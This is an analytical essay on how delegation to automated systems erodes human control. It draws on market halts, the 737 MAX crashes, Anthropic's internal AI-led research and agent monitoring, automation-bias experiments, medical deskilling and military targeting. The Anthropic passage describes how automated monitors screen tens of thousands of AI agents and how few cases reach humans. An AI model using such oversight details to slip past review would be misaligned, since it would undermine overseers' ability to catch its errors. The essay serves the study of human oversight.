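The United States already had circuit breakers, which halt trading across the market after a large fall, but this fall was too small to trigger them. Regulators first added five-minute pauses for individual shares, then replaced them with moving price bands outside which a share cannot trade. They also lowered the thresholds for the whole market, so a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. These market-wide halts worked as intended four times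 in March 2020. But on 24 August 2015 the rules for single shares produced nearly 1,300 halts, which made it harder to price the funds that hold those shares and may have prolonged the disorder.

None of this involved modern AI. It shows that simple programs can together cause a loss of control even when each owner controls their own, much as the 50 banks did, and that institutions can regain control by slowing the machines down. Slowing them down works well in a market because a market can stop, unlike an aircraft in flight.

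### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like earlier 737s, so that airlines would not have to pay to retrain pilots in simulators, and it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to achieve this. When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS turned the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

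The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS read only one of them on each flight. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds if the sensor still showed a steep angle. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

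On 29 October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Soon after take-off from Jakarta, the captain's controls shook to warn of a stall, the instruments disagreed about speed and altitude, and the automated MCAS software began pushing the nose down. The captain countered this more than 20 times without knowing what was causing it. He then handed the controls to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. A third pilot in the cockpit helped them work out that they should cut power to the motor that moves the tail, and they landed safely.

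After that crash, Boeing told pilots to use those cut-off switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so within a few minutes of take-off, after one of the plane's sensors failed. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept the pilots from moving it with the hand-turned wheel. They apparently switched the motor back on to help move the tail, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

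American and French investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report said too little about the crew's handling of speed and power. That criticism is partly fair, but Boeing's design depended on pilots diagnosing the fault within seconds while unrelated alarms confused them. A US House committee found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic.

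MCAS followed a fixed rule. It did not learn, and people would not now call it AI, but it automated every step from sensing to execution using a single instrument. The pilots kept formal authority and could switch it off, but the first crew did not know what to switch off, and the second crew switched it off and then could not physically perform the task that remained. Competition also contributed, because the wish to avoid retraining helped keep pilots ignorant of the system.

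Unlike the pilots, regulators regained control, by grounding the MAX worldwide within days of the second crash. The United States kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once per event and leave pilots able to overpower it. Airlines lost a lot of money, but they could fly other aircraft in the meantime. A country that shut down its grid software for that long might have nothing to replace it with.

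### A fast handover inside an AI company

Boeing and the exchanges worked under regulators who could demand changes. Delegation can move much faster inside a company that builds the AI, uses it and needs nobody's permission. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

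The figure comes from the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" is the second-highest level, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above the next level down, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any of the areas measured.

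Anthropic compiled these numbers itself from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to make the ratings. The models might overrate their own work, or the records might describe the AI's part more fully than the human's. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on AI use in research for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

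METR later examined Anthropic with access to its staff and unreleased results. It did not check the 26%, but it estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also found that AI served mainly as an assistant and that human researchers remained in control. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the cuts by saying that the details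 would help others go faster.

The details of supervision may matter more than the 26%. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automatic system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Like the invented bank's reviewers, people see only the exceptions a program selects, though this may well be the only practical way to supervise so many agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the company's code, which gives managers a reason to automate the review as well.

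The Anthropic case is good evidence that delegation can happen in months where little stands in its way, but much weaker evidence of how fast a regulated utility would move. In a laboratory, programmers can usually undo a bad change to code, the staff are experts in the tool they supervise, and nobody loses heat or water if an experiment fails. Anthropic's staff were also leading nearly all of this work six months earlier, so they could presumably do it again, only more slowly.

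### What a panel of experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts how much harm they expected from this kind of delegation. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

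One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covered people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control, possibly leaving people feeling disempowered or mentally weaker. Experts rated only risks they claimed to know about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one. Each divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

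The experts did this once assuming that institutions carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take sensible, cost-effective precautions. With precautions, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was above 5% for every risk and above 10% for only five. Loss of agency was not one of the five, so its average was between 5% and 10%. It was also not among the five most severe risks without precautions, but power centralisation, a related risk, was. The average estimated chance of catastrophe from power centralisation was 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. That interval reflects uncertainty about the average, and individual experts differed more widely. Across the survey, typical ratings clustered around "substantial" harm, but experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was.

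There are good reasons to doubt the estimate of a 5% to 10% chance within five years, which would be alarming if accurate. Saeri and colleagues point out that their experts are risk specialists without a forecasting record, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The estimate could also be too low as a guide to gradual disempowerment, because the experts were not estimating whether people will keep control. The researchers note that a scale of deaths and dollars suits sudden disasters better than slow social change, and a society could delegate a great deal by 2030 without any disaster.

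### Adoption is slower elsewhere

Most organisations are far less automated than Anthropic. US Census figures show that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, which leaves nearly four in five not using it. The figures were cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and by the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *AI and Employment*.

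The national percentage of firms that use AI can overstate or understate how far essential services are automated. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts as a user, although it has delegated nothing important. A utility that supplies five million people also counts as one firm, so a few large operators could automate essential services without changing the percentage much.

In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of the firms they surveyed already used AI. Of the uses those firms reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it. The survey predates the thousands of agents that Anthropic now runs, so the 2% figure has probably risen.

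## Whether people still decide when a machine advises them

Few institutions let AI act entirely alone. Usually a person approves its recommendations or can overrule them, and institutions point to that person when they promise to stay in control. But that person can show automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, is called algorithm aversion.

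### How approval becomes a formality

A reviewer who has to approve 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 28.8 seconds for each, if she takes no breaks. The invented bank's reviewers began with 100 payments a day, which gave them 288 seconds for each payment. To give 1,000 recommendations the same attention, an employer would need ten people. A single reviewer could check about 100 properly and approve the rest without reading them, or glance at them all, and in both cases every recommendation would be recorded as approved by a human.

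More time does not help her much if, like the grid operator, she sees only the machine's summary. She can then judge only whether the recommendation looks plausible. This is a poor test because AI errors are now often plausible falsehoods instead of obvious failures, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of military cadets.

Misplaced trust in a machine is hard to avoid because trusting one with a good record is usually sensible. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 5,000 good recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully. A more accurate machine makes fewer mistakes, but its supervisors may catch a smaller share of them. They may also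 lose the skill to catch mistakes if they no longer do the task themselves.

Fear of blame can also lead people to accept a machine's advice. Psychologists have found that people condemn harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Which choice counts as inaction depends on how the organisation sets up the decision. Refusing is the passive choice when a human is in the loop and must approve the action, but when a human is on the loop and can only intervene to stop it, the passive choice is to go along with the machine, and anyone who objects will have to answer for the result. The bank's rule that reviewers must type a reason for disagreeing had a similar effect. An organisation can therefore push its staff toward approval without changing their formal authority.

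Even a diligent reviewer can make things worse. Suppose a program gets 20 of 1,000 recommendations wrong. A reviewer who catches 10 of those mistakes but also overrules 10 of the 980 good recommendations leaves the total at 20 mistakes. If she overrules 30 good ones, the total doubles to 40. The more accurate the program, the fewer good recommendations she can overrule before she adds more mistakes than she removes, and a manager who looks only at the totals may reasonably decide to do without her. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. When the machine recommends something irreversible, such as firing a missile, a wrong refusal may do far less harm than a wrong approval, so a reviewer who refuses too often may still be worth having.

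### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues measured both errors among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course and offered a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

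Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy, using a guide to the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of the real rounds, a teammate offered its own identification after they answered, and they could then keep or change their answer. The survey described this teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomised both these descriptions and whether the advice was right.

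The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

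The adjustment for practice scores matters because people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. The gap between the groups remained after the adjustment.

Cadets also rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public did so in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that aversion is much more common than bias, and that whatever protects cadets from bias does not protect them from aversion. But the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so 45% of all trials would mean that people rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. The count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change. It is safer to read the 45% as the share of trials in which people received correct advice and did not switch,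 which is weak evidence of how much they distrusted it.

Cadets sensibly took into account whether an adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Cadets treated human and AI advisers much the same.

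The researchers suggest that the cadets did better because of their training at West Point, which includes the use of AI, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The academy also selects its students, and the public took the survey in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this three-year gap doesn't matter much because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. Their argument is convincing about the ability to identify aircraft, but less so about the willingness to trust an AI, since by 2025 many more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes.

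The cadets were also students answering a survey that typically took 12 minutes, with no lives at stake. Officers using targeting software such as the US military's Maven system may be exhausted, frightened or under fire. The experiment could not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alert, because participants always gave their own answer before they heard any advice. Many real reviewers see the recommendation first, or never form their own view, so the experiment may understate how often they follow bad advice.

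### How much people know about AI

The 702 members of the public came from an earlier survey, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. About 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom did the same aircraft task. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience.

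People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. The researchers see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If they are right, a short introductory course could make operators trust AI advice more without making them better at spotting errors.

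That conclusion needs some care because the survey recorded how often people switched after any AI advice, right or wrong, and switching to a right answer is not bias. Few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. A simpler comparison, by practice score, may be more useful. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25% of the time. Confidence in their own ability seems to make people rely less on the machine, which is another reason to worry about lost skill.

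Weaker evidence comes from an undergraduate thesis that put 113 people in a position like Stanislav Petrov's, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of an American missile attack to be false. Participants worked through five imaginary crises with North Korea, with 105 seconds in each to read 25 warning signs, estimate the risk of an attack and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the signs looked fairly harmless, but what appeared to be an AI system put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended striking first.

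Of the people whose AI had given good advice in the first four crises, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those with no AI. Among people who had seen the AI make one glaring mistake earlier, only 9.1% launched, so that one mistake was enough to make them rely on their own judgment again.

Each group had fewer than 50 people, so the result depends on a handful of launches. Most participants said they had no relevant expertise, and all knew that no missiles would fly. The experiment also had no group with a human adviser, so it cannot show whether people were deferring to AI or would have deferred to any confident expert. The result suggests that experience of failure is worth testing as a form of training, but it provides very little evidence of how often real officers would launch.

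### Patriot and Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the crews supervising two American Patriot missile batteries did not stop them from shooting down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and was made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

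On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement. The ship's data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending toward them, so they may have misread the system more than distrusted it, and calling this algorithm aversion may be too simple.

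Neither a rule that crews must follow the machine nor a rule that they must doubt it would have prevented both disasters. The first might have saved the airliner, and the second the Tornado. A human check is useful only if the person can tell a good output from a bad one, and both crews failed to do this with working equipment in front of them.

### Whether skills fade

The best recent evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths inside the bowel. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years. The equipment turned the AI on for some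 days and off for others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after it arrived.

Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for age and sex. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and so became less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the image less when AI was helping.

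However, other things changed during those months besides the doctors' habits. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before it arrived. The data also fit the explanation Budzyń and colleagues give, that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because they compare it with doctors whose unaided work has already suffered.

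Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, warn against treating the result as a reason to retreat from AI. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it will need when the tool is missing or misleading. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. They had reason to be cautious, since *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

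A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of colonoscopies before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. For the six experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

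Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian study might also have missed a real loss. It excluded small growths, and the less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a decline. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

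Both studies measured only people who learned the job before the AI arrived, which is their main gap on the question of control. A doctor who has let a skill slip for three months can probably recover it fairly quickly, but one who has never worked without the AI has no earlier skill to recover. Grid operators whose older colleagues have retired will soon be in the same position.

### What makes a veto real

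A human veto is real if the reviewer can form her own judgement, refuse without being punished, and count on the organisation to cope with the refusal. These conditions depend more on how the organisation arranges the work than on the reviewer's character.

It can start by basing each reviewer's workload on how long a proper check takes, instead of dividing the day's recommendations among whoever is on duty. The reviewer should see evidence that the machine did not select, such as the raw radar track or a phone call to someone at the scene. For important decisions, she should record her own answer before she sees the machine's, as the cadets did. Kahn and colleagues report that the designs that best reduce automation bias make people verify the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so adding an explanation to each recommendation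 is not enough. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend screens that show how uncertain the AI is and which part of the image prompted its marker, so that the doctor has something to check.

Skills need regular use, so Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and to measure separately how well staff perform with and without it. A hospital that measures only how well doctors perform with AI will not notice their skills declining as long as the AI compensates. Professional bodies have begun to act on this concern. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* sets out what doctors need before they adopt AI, what their training should contain and what they must do to stay competent.

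All this costs money, and the AI-off periods may also reduce accuracy, because a doctor working without AI may miss a growth that the AI would have caught. Simulation avoids that problem but is less like the real job. An organisation under pressure from competitors will be tempted to cut the AI-off periods first, since they have no visible benefit on an ordinary day.

Training individuals will not help if the rules require them to defer to the machine. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures can direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with senior officers. An organisation that wants honest refusals should require the same justification whether reviewers agree or disagree with the machine, and judge them by what they could have known at the time. It also needs a workable alternative when someone refuses the machine's advice,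 which the invented bank no longer had.

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers are deciding by occasionally inserting recommendations it knows are wrong. Airports do something similar with baggage screeners, whose X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a weapon to an ordinary bag. An agreement rate can't show whether reviewers are deciding, because the bank's 97% would be excellent if the program were right 97% of the time and the reviewers refused exactly the other 3%, but worthless if they refused at random. For a decision that may come up once in a career, or never, an organisation can run this test only in exercises, where no lives are at stake.

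## Why military competition over speed favours automation

An army that is slower than its enemy may lose its weapons before it can use them. Suppose one force needs two minutes to find a target, identify it and fire, while its enemy needs ten. The faster force can destroy a missile launcher while the enemy is still deciding whether to use it. Even if it misses, it can move before the enemy fires back, so the enemy keeps acting on old information. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, called this operating at "machine speed". Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, counts this speed among the reasons armed forces want AI.

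### Weapons that already fire by themselves

Armed forces first automated the decision to fire where people were too slow. Because the Earth is curved, a ship's radar 20 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves until it is about 28 kilometres away. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and one flying at twice the speed of sound takes about 40. In that time the crew has to notice the missile, make sure it is not a friendly aircraft, choose a weapon and fire.

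The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980, is a ship's last defence against missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it detects incoming missiles with its own radar, assesses whether they threaten the ship and fires up to 75 rounds a second without further human approval. Its range is about 1.5 kilometres, which leaves roughly five seconds to stop a missile travelling just below the speed of sound. A sailor can switch it off, so there is a human on the loop, but nobody can judge a particular shot in five seconds. Crews have more choice with the Aegis system, which controls longer-range missiles on American cruisers and destroyers. They can approve each shot, or set rules in advance about a threat's speed, height and direction and let the system fire at anything that matches. Land-based Patriot batteries also have one mode that needs an operator's approval and another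 that fires unless the operator stops it.

Navies have suffered both from leaving these systems off and from leaving them on. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was on standby. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, to distract an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx in automatic mode on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Patriot batteries caused greater harm in 2003, when they shot down friendly aircraft.

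Navies accept these risks because they can limit them. The gun's short range keeps most mistakes local. Crews turn on the automatic mode when they expect missiles and turn it off when friendly aircraft are near, and the expected target is usually a missile with nobody aboard. The captain still sets the rules for when the gun fires, as engineers do for a protective relay. A drone that searches a town for hours has none of these limits, since it will meet situations its makers did not foresee and its targets may be people. The long use of automatic defences therefore shows that armed forces will give up individual firing decisions to save a ship, but it is much weaker evidence that they will do so when they attack.

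### From firing to finding targets

In an attack, most of the delay comes before anyone fires, while analysts look for targets and officers work out which weapons could hit those targets. The US military's main tool for speeding this up is the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders make decisions. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google worked on the project until its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over in 2018.

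CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how the system works. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone footage, and a person checks the label. The user can then select the target and see which aircraft or other weapons could strike it, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. The software therefore does much of the sensing, assessing and recommending, but people still make the decisions. By 2024, the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data.

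The best-known measure of the system's effect comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped to develop it. With roughly 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people and which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. Kahn and colleagues later cited the study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but Probasco reports a cut of about that size in the number of people, not in time.

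The corps also did this in exercises, which began with simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets, so no enemy was hiding or shooting back. Probasco relied largely on interviews with people who had built or used the system, and she gives no figures for how often either cell chose the wrong target. In other tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and it did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training data. It has probably improved since.

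Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, assuming nobody did anything else and no decision needed a second opinion. Mistakes in these decisions can kill people, unlike those of the reviewer with 1,000 recommendations a day, who had only 28.8 seconds for each.

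Maven had its first big test in war in 2026. According to CSIS, it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. The comparison is hard to check, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Part of the system ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model, which lets analysts ask questions in ordinary English. CSIS quotes an anonymous official who said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

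CSIS suggests that the system speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour. That may be true, but none of these figures, including the number of targets struck, measures how carefully people checked the targets.

### The race as a game

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each choose whether to automate the decision to fire or keep humans in it. The table uses invented numbers to show how good each outcome is for each country, with A's payoff first.

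| | B keeps humans | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps humans** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps humans, A gets 3 by keeping them too and 4 by automating, because its forces would be faster. If B automates, A gets 1 by keeping humans and 2 by automating. A therefore does better by automating whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both automate and get 2, although both would have got 3 by keeping humans. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the 50 invented banks faced one too.

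Automated weapons can also hit their own side or start fights that nobody wanted. Suppose the expected harm from such accidents lowers the payoff of automating alone from 4 to 2.5. If B keeps humans, A now gets 3 by doing the same and only 2.5 by automating. Mutual restraint becomes stable, because neither country gains by automating alone.

Mutual automation is also still stable, because a country that faces an automated rival gets 2 by automating and only 1 by keeping humans. The result now depends on what each country expects the other to do. If A thinks there is a probability p that B will keep humans, A's expected payoff is 3p + 1(1 − p) from keeping humans and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) from automating. Keeping humans is better for A only if p is greater than 2/3, or about 67%.

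Relying on a rival to keep people in control of its weapons requires a lot of trust in its software. A satellite can count missile silos, but it cannot show whether a drone waits for a person's approval, and an army could change that setting overnight.

The example also assumes that accidents matter only to a country that automates alone. If they reduced each automated country's payoff by 1.5 whether or not its rival automated, mutual automation would be worth only 0.5, and keeping humans would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The argument that competition forces automation therefore depends on how the harm from accidents compares with the harm from being slower than the enemy, and nobody has good figures for either.

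Governments will act on the payoffs they expect. Horowitz suggests that people tend to overrate a new technology at first, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and judge it accurately only with experience. A government in the early stage might expect a payoff of 4 when the true payoff is 2.5, and start a race that a better-informed government would have avoided. He expects the danger to be greatest when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious safety problems. His model is conceptual and not based on data, and he notes that not every technology follows this pattern.

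### How two automated forces could start a fight

Suppose A and B both send uncrewed boats to patrol a disputed strait. A's boats jam the radar of any vessel that comes within 500 metres. B's boats treat jamming as the start of an attack and fire at its source. When A's boats come under fire, they call in a missile from the nearest battery, which also responds automatically.

A current carries one of B's boats to within 499 metres. Within ten seconds there is jamming, gunfire and a missile launch, and each side's commanders receive a report that the other side attacked. Each rule was defensible by itself, but neither country could have tested how the two sets of rules would interact, because both kept theirs secret. The commanders can still order their boats to stop, but they must decide after taking losses, without knowing what the enemy intended, and while the enemy's boats may still be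 firing.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that the speed, autonomy and unpredictability of military AI create routes to escalation that traditional deterrence may not handle. This is plausible, but no known war has begun this way. When the Jarrett's gun reacted to the Missouri's chaff, one ship's defences did set off another's, though on a small scale and between ships on the same side.

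People often compare this danger to the 2010 flash crash. The causes are similar, but a military spiral would be harder to stop or undo. An exchange can halt trading and cancel trades, but no one has the authority to halt two hostile navies, and the loss of a ship can't be reversed. A trader who panics can also leave the market, while a commander who withdraws may lose control of the strait.

However, fighting is slower than trading. Boats need minutes to reach each other, missiles take time to arrive and guns run out of ammunition, so the two sides cannot attack and respond thousands of times a second. Cyberattacks and jamming are the main exceptions. An automated clash at sea would probably spread more slowly than a market crash but be harder to stop.

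Faster conventional war could also affect how countries control their nuclear weapons. Horowitz explains that a country might fear losing a conventional war before its leaders could make a reasoned decision about nuclear use. It might then adopt launch on warning, or authorise local commanders in advance to fire. He also notes the counterargument that nuclear war plans already assume a conventional war that is going badly and leaves little time. That is less reassuring where nuclear and conventional forces share command links, because an attack meant to stop tanks could also cut nuclear forces off from their commanders.

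### Why armed forces might hold back

Commanders generally want more control over their weapons, and drones they cannot predict give them less. Horowitz argues that leaders dislike losing options in a crisis and that armed forces have strong reasons not to delegate full control to machines. This is a good argument about weapons of mass destruction, but he notes that dictators may see things differently. A ruler who fears a coup may trust a fleet of drones run by a few loyalists more than a squadron of pilots who could turn on him, because automation shifts control from his officers to him.

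Unreliable weapons also lose battles. Horowitz points out that armed forces want their systems to work, and that the difficulty of testing AI is a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. In the game, a system that shoots at its own side may never have been worth the payoff of 4. But a country losing a war may accept an error rate it would have rejected in peacetime, and may be right to if the people the system replaces are exhausted and making mistakes.

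A deeper objection is that acting fast does not always require deciding fast. An interception may leave only seconds, but a strike on a bridge can usually wait while someone thinks about it. Most of the delay in targeting came from gathering data rather than from human judgement. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer quoted by CSIS that before these tools analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In a 60-minute job, that is about 58 minutes of gathering and 2 of analysis. Software that cuts the gathering time by 90% would finish the job in just under 8 minutes, nearly eight times faster, without reducing the time for analysis.

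Faster machines can give people more time to decide. Horowitz notes that if software recognises a missile launch a minute sooner, a leader has an extra minute to consider how to respond.

This is probably the best reason to think armed forces can have both speed and human judgement, but it may not last. Thinking took 3% of the time in the 60-minute job and takes almost a quarter in the 8-minute one. As the rest of the process gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, so commanders who still want more speed will look next at cutting the delay the person causes. Human review became the bottleneck for Anthropic's code in the same way.

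Armed forces are also slow to adopt new technology. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better, faster-loading ones. In a more recent survey, soldiers calling for air support preferred aircraft with pilots aboard to equally capable drones. Since 2019, the Pentagon has wanted to link all its sensors and commanders in one network. But according to CSIS, government auditors found in April 2025 that it still had no framework to guide the work and was not tracking progress toward concrete goals.

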